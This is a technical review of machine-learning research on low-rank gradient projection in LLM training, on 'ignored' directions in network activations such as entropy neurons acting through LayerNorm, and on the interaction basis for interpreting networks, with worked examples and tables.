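
Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal Low-Rank Stochastic Gradient Estimation for LLM Training* that Zhao and colleagues showed that the gradient of a 1,024 × 1,024 value matrix in an attention layer typically has only around 10 dominant eigenvalues. But the GaLore run at that width used a rank of 256, and researchers later found a large share of the gradient outside subspaces of even higher rank.

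Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla (2025), in *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training*, trained a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters on C4. They divided the norm of the projected gradient by the norm of the full gradient, and grouped the results by the seven types of weight matrix in each of the model's 24 blocks. At rank 512, the ratio started above 50% for every type, dropped rapidly early in training, and was consistently lower in deeper layers.

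Rajabi and colleagues call this ratio a share of the gradient's energy and conclude that 20–30% of the energy is lost at rank 1,024. But energy usually means the squared norm, and squaring 70–80% gives 49–64%, so between about a third and a half is lost. The table converts their ratios to shares of the squared norm. Its last column gives the share that a random subspace would keep on average if the model has a width of 2,048, like Zhao and colleagues' model of the same size.

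| Rank | Share of norm kept | Share of squared norm kept | Random subspace, squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40–50% | 16–25% | 12.5% |
| 512 | above 50% at first, then falling | above 25% at first, then falling | 25% |
| 1,024 | 70–80% | 49–64% | 50% |

By this measure, the chosen subspaces did only moderately better than chance. The gradient may be spread over many directions, or the subspace may have been out of date by the time it was applied. In either case the discarded part was large, which is hard to reconcile with later layers ignoring many output directions. If they ignored 1,024 of the 2,048 directions throughout training, all gradients would lie in the other 1,024, and a rank-1,024 subspace fitted to earlier gradients should have kept nearly all of the later ones. This reasoning applies only to matrices for which the method projects the output side.

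The difference between layers fits the Jacobian measurements reported earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian of the last block alone had a far higher effective rank than the Jacobian of all the blocks together, so a gradient that passes back through fewer blocks should be less concentrated. Balzano and colleagues mention evidence that deeper layers tend to have more low-rank structure, which is the opposite trend. However, they are discussing the total change in the weights over training, which can have low rank even when the gradient at each step does not, if the scattered parts of the gradients average out.

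The subspace also drifts during training. The drift could come from weight updates, which can change the directions that later layers respond to, or from differences in the tokens between batches. Only weight updates could alter the set of ignored directions. Researchers could separate the two causes by freezing the weights and computing gradients on many batches. If a direction carries gradient in any of those batches, later layers do not ignore it, even if it falls outside the leading subspace in all the others.

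Rajabi and colleagues instead inferred from the discarded part that nearly any subspace would do about as well. They measured how fast the projection error would change if the subspace rotated, and found small derivatives in most layers. This is weak evidence because the derivative is exactly zero for any subspace spanned by the gradient's own singular vectors, however steeply the singular values fall, and because it shrinks with the square of the gradient's size.

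Their training experiments are more informative. They compared four ways of updating the subspace: singular value decomposition, a gradual tracking method, a random walk and a fresh random choice. With no other changes, gradual tracking gave the lowest loss. The researchers then added two corrections. One converts Adam's running averages to the new subspace at each refresh, and the other rescales the discarded part of the gradient and adds it back to the update. With both corrections, the random methods matched or slightly beat gradual tracking. For the fresh random choice, restoring the discarded part helped more than converting the averages. The random methods caught up only when the update included the discarded part, which suggests that this part contained something useful.

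### A projection that keeps only noise

The strongest directions of a batch gradient can also be the wrong ones to keep. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a regression problem in which GaLore fails to converge. The unknown is a 20 × 20 matrix. The average loss depends only on its first 8 rows, but the gradient on each sample also contains a large noise term in the last 12. When GaLore computes its rank-12 subspace, the 12 strongest directions are all noise, so it keeps those and discards the 8 directions that could reduce the loss.

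(The paper describes the noise term as present or absent with equal probability. It is probably meant to be positive or negative with equal probability, since the noise would otherwise not average to zero, and a refresh on a noiseless sample would find the right directions.)

This is the two-token example on a larger scale. If the noise comes from the individual samples' losses, each sample responds strongly to the last 12 rows, and the responses cancel in the average. A leading subspace can therefore consist entirely of directions that the average loss doesn't depend on, while the discarded part contains all the directions that it does depend on. Pan and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that GaLore, with gradient descent and momentum, converges without noise but can diverge when the noise is large.

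Their repair ensures that no part of the gradient is permanently lost. In each period, every block of weights has a probability q of receiving a full-rank update computed from the discarded part, G − PPᵀG, divided by q. Otherwise it receives the usual low-rank update, computed from PPᵀG divided by 1 − q. On average the two give back the whole gradient:

(1 − q) × PPᵀG / (1 − q) + q × (G − PPᵀG) / q = G.

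They combined this with Muon, a recent optimiser, and called the result GUM. GUM converged on the regression problem, and they proved that, for a fixed q, it converges at the same rate as Muon without projection.

Language models with 60 million to 350 million parameters had an average accuracy on seven reasoning tests that was 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points higher when trained with GUM than with GaLore. The restored part of the gradient may explain the gain, but some of it may come from Muon, because ordinary training with Muon also beat ordinary training with a version of Adam by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

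### Projections that do not look for a leading subspace

Some methods choose the subspace at random, independently of the gradient. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training by Various-Grained Low-Rank Projection of Gradients*, analyse the estimate GPPᵀ, where G is the gradient and the entries of P are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/r, for rank r. The average of this estimate over random choices of P is exactly G. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is (m + 1)/r times the squared norm of G, where m is the length of G's rows. With a row length of 2,048 and a rank of 512, the expected squared error is about four times the squared norm of G.

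Training can still succeed because the errors average out over many steps. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with this estimate converges for any sufficiently smooth loss, but it requires a smaller step. In this example, the step is about a fifth of the standard safe step for exact gradients. Their proof doesn't assume that the gradient has low rank, so the success of a low-rank training method isn't evidence that the gradient has low rank or that later layers ignore some directions.

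Li and colleagues found that a random projection should treat all directions equally when nothing is known about how the gradient varies between samples, because this minimises an upper bound on the expected error. When some of that variation can be estimated, it is better to sample the more important directions more often. A low-rank gradient is useful in the second case, because the projection can then sample mostly from a few directions.

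### Weights that write into an ignored direction

Suppose later layers ignore u throughout training. Then uᵀW, the combination of weights that writes into u, gets no gradient, so under plain gradient descent it keeps its random initial values unless weight decay shrinks it.

In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is now the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.99997, so the weights halve about every 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps the remaining fraction is

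0.99997^100,000 ≈ exp(−3) ≈ 0.05.

At a constant learning rate, about 5% of the initial value is left. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the run, the total decay is half as large and about 22% is left. This calculation applies only from the point when later layers begin to ignore u. If that happens halfway through a run at a constant rate, the weights end at about 22% of their value at the halfway point.

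With Adam, a zero gradient along u does not guarantee that uᵀW stays still, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the output is p₁ + 2p₂, so that later layers ignore (2, −1). The gradient for the second row of W is always twice the gradient for the first. Adam divides out this difference and moves both rows by the same amount, so p changes in proportion to

(1, 1) = 0.6 × (1, 2) + 0.2 × (2, −1).

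The second part lies in the ignored direction, so it doesn't affect the output, but it gradually replaces the initial values with a by-product of training. This doesn't happen when u is the axis of a single neuron, because the gradients of that neuron's weights are all zero and Adam doesn't change them.

Muon treats the matrix as a whole. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) explains that it keeps the singular directions of the averaged gradient and replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, approximately in practice. A direction with exactly zero gradient still gets no update, but one with a tiny gradient can get as large an update as the direction with the largest gradient. Weights that write into a nearly ignored direction may therefore move far from their initial values.

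The choice of optimiser also affects the rank of the gradient. In a small vision transformer that Zhong and colleagues trained on images from 100 classes, the gradients kept a higher effective rank under Muon than under a version of Adam. (They cite Roy and Vetterli's measure.)

The decay calculation suggests a further check on candidate directions in models whose initial weights are public, such as OLMo 3. If u is the axis of a single neuron that later layers have ignored since the start of training, the final weights into that neuron should be a scaled-down copy of the initial ones, with the scale set by the learning-rate schedule and decay strength. If the final weights point in a different direction from the initial ones, they must have had a nonzero gradient at some stage, so later layers cannot have ignored that neuron on every training input.

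## Can a direction that looks ignored still affect the output?

A direction that looks ignored can still affect the output. A language model's last weight matrix may map a direction to zero, but the normalisation layer before it divides the whole activation by its size, so a change along that direction can alter every output score. A direction can also have almost no effect on the output for inputs like the training data and a large effect for others. In both cases, the weights that write into the direction are less free to vary than they appear.

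### Dividing by the norm

In GPT-2 models, a step called LayerNorm comes before every layer that reads the residual stream, including the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the stream's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another learned number, the bias.

Subtracting the mean creates a direction that later layers really ignore. Adding the same number to every entry of the stream raises the mean by that number, so the subtraction removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. This holds for every input, however large the number. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, therefore remove this direction from the weights before analysing a model.

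The division has the opposite effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model just divides the stream r by its length ‖r‖ and multiplies by the unembedding W_U. The logits, which are the scores for each possible next token, are then

z = W_U r / ‖r‖.

Suppose r has two perpendicular components. One has length 10 and determines W_U r. The other has length t and lies along a unit direction u with W_U u = 0, so it adds nothing to W_U r, but it raises the length of r from 10 to √(100 + t²). At t = 10 the length is 14.1, and normalization shrinks every logit to 0.71 of its value at t = 0. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities become more even. The table shows the effect on two tokens whose logits differ by 4 when t is 0.

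| Unread component t | Length of r | Logits relative to t = 0 | Probability of the likelier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.995 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 94.4% |
| 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 78.0% |

Differentiating the logits along u gives

J u = −(u·r / ‖r‖²) z.

At t = 0, the stream has no component along u (u·r = 0), so the effect does not appear in the Jacobian. At t = 10, a further step of length 1 shrinks every logit by about 5%. The Jacobian Gram matrix K averages squared responses over the dataset, so uᵀKu is positive if even one input has a nonzero component along u. If nothing writes into u, t is 0 on every input and K has a zero eigenvalue along u, but a large enough step would still change the output through the higher-order effects described earlier.

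Common shortcuts such as inspecting the unembedding alone or holding the divisor fixed (as Golden's detached Jacobian does) miss the effect on every input. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from a fixed divisor in GPT-2 Small. They estimated how much each attention head's output adds directly to the correct token's logit, then compared this with the effect of removing that output from the final stream and letting the divisor change. The estimates were off by about 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

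### Entropy neurons

Some trained neurons act mainly by changing the divisor. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found them while looking for neurons with large weights, which they expected to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights. In a medium-sized replica of GPT-2, a neuron in the last layer had the 15th-largest weight norm, but its effect on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so this neuron seemed to do almost nothing.

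The researchers then fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values. LayerNorm's divisor rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens, also rose, so they called the neuron an entropy neuron.

Another neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction, and raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy. If the stream vector had no component along this line, a push in either direction would have lengthened the vector. The stream must therefore usually have such a component already, so on real text, small changes along the line have a first-order effect on the divisor.

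Gurnee and colleagues warned that forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, possibly because the residual stream sometimes has a component opposite to what the neuron writes, which the neuron would first have to cancel.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the singular values of the model's unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero around the 755th. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions.

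The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and measured the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the divisor held at its original value, to separate the neuron's direct effect from its effect through the divisor. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

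The divisor accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where the neurons must also have a sizeable direct effect on the logits.

Entropy neurons affect the output most when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the second half by copying the first, so it becomes very confident, and the activations of several entropy neurons change. When the researchers capped one of these neurons at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. With repeated six-token phrases in natural text, it fell by up to 20%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

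The behavioural loss therefore constrains the weights that write into these directions, even though the unembedding barely reads the directions. In the arithmetic example, deleting the unread component of length 10 would make every logit 41% larger, which would change the behavioural loss but not the most likely token.

Long training with weight decay shrinks unused weights. If the weights into an apparently ignored direction are still large afterward, some later computation probably depends on them.

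The reason the unembedding has these nearly unread directions is less clear. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of Pythia 160M trained with and without dropout, which sets random entries of the residual stream to zero during training. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values in its unembedding, and the gap was larger for about the ten smallest. The researchers suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, so the unembedding needs fewer independent directions. If so, the nearly unread directions may be partly a by-product of dropout, but the experiment doesn't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without it.

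### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through LayerNorm's divisor, they should lose their effect when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 to work with constant divisors. Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the models, so the researchers removed one at a time, with a few training steps in between. They also fine-tuned control models with LayerNorm for the same number of steps. On a filtered sample of the Pile, a varied text collection, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model of the same size.

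In GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons stood out for their large weights and nearly equal effects on all logits in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Setting all three to their mean activations lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% and changed its loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the control, so fine-tuning by itself had weakened the neurons. In the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed measurably.

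This is stronger evidence than the ablations alone, because the neurons have almost the same weights in the control and in the model without LayerNorm, and they write into almost the same nearly unread directions. However, they affect the output only in the control, where LayerNorm's divisor can vary.

At the published learning rate and decay strength, weight decay would shrink a weight by at most 0.3% over all 500 steps of fine-tuning. The large weights are therefore not a sign that the neurons still have some use in the model without LayerNorm. Large weights are a warning sign only after training long enough for unused weights to decay.

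GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of the change. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three entropy neurons in the control model made its entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%.

The largest model, GPT-2 XL, may be an exception. Baroni and colleagues say that disabling its top three neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. However, they also say that confidence increased, as it did in the smaller models, so it is unclear which way it changed in GPT-2 XL.

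### When the top answer changes

Shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change which token ranks highest, but Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that disabling entropy neurons occasionally changes a model's answer. They gave five models prompts that contradict what the models had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from its training, or give some other answer. The models always chose the highest-ranked token.

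The researchers selected about 6 to 14 entropy neurons in the last layer of each model and set each one to its mean activation. They classified each answer as copied, learned or other, and counted how often the category changed.

| Model | Answers that changed category | Share of random neuron sets with a smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91% |
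| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. When they disabled these neurons in Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had been neither copied nor learned became copied answers, compared with 0.2% when they disabled random neurons. The effect is real in at least some of the models, but it changes at most 1% of all answers.

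In Llama-3-8B, the normalisation adds no bias after dividing, so a change in the divisor alone can't change the order of the logits. These altered answers must come from the small part of the neurons' output that affects the logits through the unembedding, apart from possible rounding errors when two logits are almost equal. In GPT-2, the divisor can also change the order, because the normalisation adds a bias after dividing. A larger divisor shrinks the rest of the signal but not the bias.

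Researchers must choose where to draw the line between read and unread directions. For GPT-2 Small, Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions as nearly unread, while Stolfo and colleagues used 12. A longer list includes directions with larger singular values, and a neuron that writes strongly into one of those can change the ranking.

The size of the change also matters. When Tighidet and colleagues set the same neurons in Llama-3-8B to about three standard deviations above their means, 99.5% of the answers changed category, compared with 0.5% at the mean. A change that large may simply disrupt the model, so the result is weak evidence of what the neurons normally do. But it shows that an effect measured near the mean can't be extrapolated to larger changes.

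In Llama-3-8B, unlike in GPT-2, the entropy neurons have smaller weights than most other neurons. So a neuron's small weights don't prove that later layers ignore the direction it writes into.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A change to a network can look harmless on almost all text but have a large effect on a few inputs. The version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09 on the unfiltered Pile, close to the original model's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three samples out of about 10,000 caused the difference in the mean. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that the fine-tuning text lacked, and the loss on individual tokens reached 5 million. LayerNorm would have kept the logits from growing large enough to produce such losses.

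Belrose and Scherlis tested individual weight directions, a more direct approach than removing LayerNorm, which is not a change along an ignored direction. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons for 25 passes through a set of small images of handwritten digits, by which point it fitted the training data almost perfectly. The network has 4,810 weights and biases, so the training Jacobian, their matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, is 4,810 by 4,810.

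About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, with nearly identical left and right singular vectors. Changes along these directions, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, survive training almost unaltered. Training amplified changes along about 500 other directions and partly cancelled them along about 750 more.

A lack of curvature would explain singular values of 1. As in the earlier analysis of gradient descent, a change shrinks fastest along steeply curved directions and stays the same size along directions with no curvature.

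The researchers then changed the final weights by a step of length 1 along each singular vector, an average change of about 0.014 per weight, and used the KL divergence to measure how far the network's predictions moved. On held-out digits, steps in the bulk had almost no effect, while steps along other directions had a notable effect. On images of random noise, the two kinds of step had about equal effects. On digits with inverted colours, steps in the bulk no longer had far less effect than the others.

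Besides ignored output directions, another possible cause is weights that training left at their random initial values. The weights that multiply the pixel in the earlier example are like this, because the pixel is black in every training image. Inverting the colours turns the pixel white, so these weights add their random values to the hidden layer. Random noise has a similar effect, because it gives every pixel a non-zero value.

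A second measurement helps separate the causes. Belrose and Scherlis took a network with random initial weights and differentiated its log-probabilities over a set of images with respect to all the weights. The resulting Jacobian had 597 extremely small singular values when the images were the digits, but only 65 when they were random noise.

Adding the same amount to all ten class scores never changes the softmax output. Each score has 64 incoming weights and a bias, so there are 65 independent ways to shift all ten scores equally. This ignored output direction would therefore account for exactly 65 of the 597 small singular values on the digits. The other 532 depend on the data. Combinations of pixels that are zero in every image could explain most of them, since each one leaves 64 first-layer weights without effect. Eight such combinations would account for 512.

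The 597 directions overlapped strongly with the bulk, but they are far fewer than the bulk's 3,000, so most of the bulk must have had a non-negligible effect on the untrained network's outputs. For a singular value to be near 1, the curvature only has to be low enough that training makes little difference in the available time.

The researchers also changed the initial weights by up to 1,000 along the one bulk direction they plotted, and the change came through training almost exactly as the training Jacobian predicted. This fits the explanation from missing inputs, because a weight that multiplies zero can take any value without affecting the output. A step that large into an ignored output direction would normally move some neurons far enough to change how later layers respond.

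These results don't carry over directly to language models, because singular values so close to 1 imply that training used no appreciable weight decay. Weight decay would have shrunk the weights in the bulk and weakened their effect on the output for unfamiliar images. Belrose and Scherlis also studied LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, and again found most singular values very close to 1. They could not compute the singular vectors in time, so they did not test whether changes in that network's bulk affect its output for unfamiliar images.

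### What a claim about an ignored direction must state

A claim that a network ignores a direction is incomplete without the later computation, the inputs and the size of the change.

Whether a direction is ignored depends on where the later computation ends and what the researchers hold fixed along the way. For example, the unembedding of GPT-2 Small nearly ignores about a dozen directions, but LayerNorm and the unembedding together do not.

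The inputs should come from a named dataset, and the test should use held-out samples. If researchers plan to delete the weights from a model that people will use on other data, they also need to test unusual inputs, such as rare characters for a language model or inverted colours for an image classifier.

A sensible minimum size for the change is the range over which the activation already varies along the direction. A small step around an entropy neuron's mean activation would not reveal its effect, which depends on how far the activation rises on repeated text. A change to the weights should be measured by how far it moves the preactivation on the input where the activation is largest. The claim that the direction is ignored also needs a tolerance for the resulting change in the output.

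A complete claim might be that a step of length 1 along u in the final residual stream, with LayerNorm active, never changes the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of more than 0.001 on 100,000 held-out tokens of English web text. In the two-token example, starting from t = 0, a step of length 1 along the unread direction gives a divergence of about 0.000004, which is within this limit, but a step of length 10 exceeds it with a divergence of about 0.018.

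## What is gained by removing ignored directions from the description of a network?

Removing the directions that later layers ignore has made some small networks simpler to describe, but the main method designed to do this did not make GPT-2 easier to interpret. The same redundancy could also help compress networks. A recent count of the weight directions that small networks need is well below the number of weights that simple pruning methods keep, but the count alone doesn't produce a smaller network.

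### The interaction basis

A layer's activation f is normally written as a list of neuron values, but any other axes for the same space would work if the next weight matrix changed to match. Bushnaq and colleagues propose axes, which they call the interaction basis, that leave out directions in which the activations never vary or in which a change doesn't affect the output. The value along each axis is a feature.

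The obvious alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. Suppose f has two uncorrelated entries with mean zero. The standard deviation of f₁ is 10, that of f₂ is 1, and the output is

y = 0.05 f₁ + 2 f₂.

PCA puts f₁ first, because it has 99% of the variance, although f₁ accounts for only 6% of the variance of y. The interaction basis takes four steps:

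1. Find the eigenvectors of the activation Gram matrix G, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. This is called whitening. In the example f̃₁ = f₁/10 and f̃₂ = f₂, so y = 0.5 f̃₁ + 2 f̃₂.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the output with respect to the whitened coordinates on each of the n inputs, stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix, and divide it by √n. Here every row of the stack is (0.5, 2) before the division.
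3. Take the singular value decomposition of the stack and drop the right singular vectors with singular values near zero. Here the direction (2, −0.5) goes, and (0.5, 2) stays with a singular value of about 2.06.
4. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

The single feature left in the example is 2.06 × (0.5 f̃₁ + 2 f̃₂) / 2.06, which is y itself. PCA would have needed both of its components to describe y. (The main formula for the interaction basis divides by the singular values in the last step, but the derivation in the same paper's appendix multiplies by them.)

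Stacking the Jacobians, unlike averaging them, stops responses of opposite sign from cancelling. The right singular vectors of the stack are eigenvectors of a Gram matrix like K, except that the derivatives are with respect to f instead of the preactivation p. Before whitening, this matrix is

M = WᵀKW,

because p = Wf. The third step therefore drops activation directions that W sends either to zero or to an ignored direction. Whitening beforehand makes each singular value measure the response to a change of typical size. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this procedure from the Kronecker approximation of the Hessian, so it relies on the same assumption that activations and Jacobians vary independently.

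The basis also doesn't depend on the units in which a network stores its activations. For any invertible matrix R, replacing f with Rf and W with WR⁻¹ changes neither the computation nor the features, except for the features' signs and an ambiguity when eigenvalues coincide. PCA lacks this property, since dividing f₁ by 100 and multiplying its weight by 100 would make f₂ the first principal component without changing y.

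### Taking the Jacobian to the next layer

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that needs less computation because it differentiates only as far as the next layer. They start with the principal components of the final layer, without whitening or rescaling them, and work backwards. At each earlier layer, they stack the Jacobians of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's whitened activations. The next layer's features are already scaled by their effect on the layer after them, so information about which features affect later layers passes back one layer at a time.

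To compare the two versions, let A(x) be the Jacobian from one layer to the next, and B(x) the Jacobian from there to the output. The original version is based on the dataset average of A(x)ᵀB(x)ᵀB(x)A(x). Working through the rescaling shows that the local version uses the average of

A(x)ᵀ M′ A(x),

where M′ is the corresponding Gram matrix for the next layer. When only one more layer follows, M′ is the average of B(x)ᵀB(x). The local version therefore treats the later response as if it were the same on every input.

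The local version can keep a direction that the output ignores. In an earlier example, multiplying averaged Jacobians made an unused direction v look used. The local version also keeps v, because M′ covers both neurons that v can reach. With exact zeros, it does not remove directions that the output uses, apart from those that whitening has already removed from the next layer. If A(x)ᵀM′A(x)v is zero on every input, later layers never respond to A(x)v.

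In a linear network, both versions produce a singular value decomposition. Write the last layer as y = W′f̃, where f̃ is the whitened activation and W′ = QΣVᵀ is the decomposition of the weights after whitening. The entries of f̃ are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the covariance of y is W′W′ᵀ = QΣ²Qᵀ, and the columns of Q are the principal components of y. The Jacobian of Qᵀy with respect to f̃ is ΣVᵀ, whose right singular vectors are the columns of V. After rescaling, the features are

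f̂ = ΣVᵀf̃ = Qᵀy.

Each feature feeds exactly one feature in the next layer, with a weight of 1, and the same argument applies to every earlier layer. A linear network with hidden layers of width 512 and ten outputs has 262,144 weights between two adjacent hidden layers, but at most ten interactions between their features.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobians of different inputs generally have different singular vectors, so one basis can't simplify all of them completely. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the singular vectors of the whole stack as a best guess, but they have not proved that this choice gives the fewest interactions.

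Transformers needed two adjustments. The researchers made LayerNorm's variance a separate feature, so a direction that matters only through the divisor still has a visible effect. To save time in attention layers, they multiplied the derivatives at different tokens by random signs and summed them. One set of signs per sequence was enough, because the limited number of sequences caused more error than the signs did. When they also used random signs across features, the error was large even with as many draws as features.

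Given that finding, the low-compute method of estimating K described earlier, which uses random signs for both tokens and output entries, might need many more passes to measure small responses accurately. For GPT-2 Small, even the local version took about 24 GPU-hours on 512,000 tokens.

### Tests on small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the local basis with PCA by counting how many interactions between adjacent layers a network needs in each basis. They measured the effect of feature j on feature i by averaging the derivative along the straight line from zero to the actual activation, multiplying it by feature j's value, and taking the root mean square over the dataset. They then removed interactions, starting with the smallest, until performance fell below a threshold. To remove an interaction, they set feature j to zero only when calculating feature i.

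The first test used five one-layer transformers, trained from different random starting points to add two numbers modulo 113. All five answered every test problem correctly. Networks like these typically represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked the first 25 features between the attention layer and the MLP in each network for ones that received input from the previous layer but had no visible effect on the next. They report about 14 among the PCA features (the ones they list add up to 15) and 3 in the local basis. Six of the PCA features were in one network. The researchers think these directions contain information left over from earlier computation.

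This is the most direct evidence that the method discards what later layers ignore, but it comes from manual inspection, and the researchers expected some false positives. The comparison also favours the local basis, whose first 25 features are less likely to include irrelevant ones because it orders features by their effect on the next layer, while PCA orders them by variance. In the layer just before the unembedding, PCA retained many more irrelevant features, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider this less interesting because one could apply PCA after the unembedding instead.

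The remaining features were no purer than PCA's. Among the top ten features in each layer, 74 in the local basis had at least 90% of their variance at a single frequency, against 68 for PCA, but without one of the networks PCA was slightly ahead, with 63 against 61. In all five networks, the local basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer to keep accuracy above 99.9%, but across the MLP this was true in only three.

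On one of the networks, the original version, with Jacobians to the output, needed 131 interactions across attention and 82 across the MLP. The local version needed 133 and 82, so its approximation made almost no difference there.

The clearest success was in five fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. In every network and between every pair of layers, the local basis needed fewer interactions than PCA to keep accuracy from falling by more than 0.1 percentage points. About 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough, compared with 3,600 possible between the two hidden layers. However, these networks are weak classifiers, with 47 to 48% accuracy, compared with about 41% for logistic regression on the pixels.

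In each layer, the local basis isolated one direction that separates the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes. PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The final layer's direction orders a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output.

The animal or vehicle label explains only 54% of the variance along this direction. To test whether the rest mattered, the researchers replaced each image's value with the average for its true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The network already chose the right category for 88.2% of images, so correcting every confusion between animals and vehicles, while changing little else, should raise accuracy to about 54.0% (47.6 / 0.882). The observed gain is close to this, which supports their interpretation of the direction and suggests that most of the other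 variance is noise.

### Language models

The same method gave little benefit in GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of interactions in either basis while raising the loss by less than 0.1. The local basis did slightly better in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. An increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%. The researchers chose this threshold arbitrarily to compare the two bases, and they do not claim that such an increase is unimportant.

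Many interactions are left after these removals. Between two layers of 768 features each, the remaining 5 to 20% would be about 29,000 to 118,000 interactions. The researchers found no evidence that the features divide into separate modules. They counted interactions rather than discarded directions, so the experiment doesn't show how many directions GPT-2 Small ignores.

The features were no easier to interpret than principal components. In the block the researchers examined most closely, the token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance of the first four features. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain why other text activated it moderately.

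In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, the local basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. The researchers computed this model's Jacobians from about 20 times as many tokens, so either the larger sample or the smaller model could explain the better result. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data. They thought the network would still be too densely connected for the analysis they wanted even if the share of removable interactions rose from 80% to 90%.

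### More features than dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the method fails in language models because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. Networks may instead use superposition, storing many features along overlapping directions and relying on only a few being active at once. When they introduced the interaction basis, Bushnaq and colleagues had already suggested that a better method might need more basis vectors than dimensions.

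If a two-dimensional layer represents five features and later layers use all five, those layers respond to both dimensions, so no direction can be removed. Any choice of two axes will also mix the features. The network may still have a simple description, because each input uses only a few features, but removing directions that are ignored on every input will not reveal it.

A commenter on the forum summary of *The Local Interaction Basis* suggested another possible cause. Attention converts scores into weights with a softmax, and when one token already receives nearly all the weight, small changes to the scores have almost no effect. A direction can then look unimportant in the Jacobian even though a larger change along it would shift attention to other tokens.

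The summary recommends methods that allow for superposition. Researchers had already made progress with one such method, sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues found the features from these autoencoders subjectively easier to interpret than their own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists several later papers by members of the group, including one on training such dictionaries to find functionally important features and two on splitting the weights into parts.

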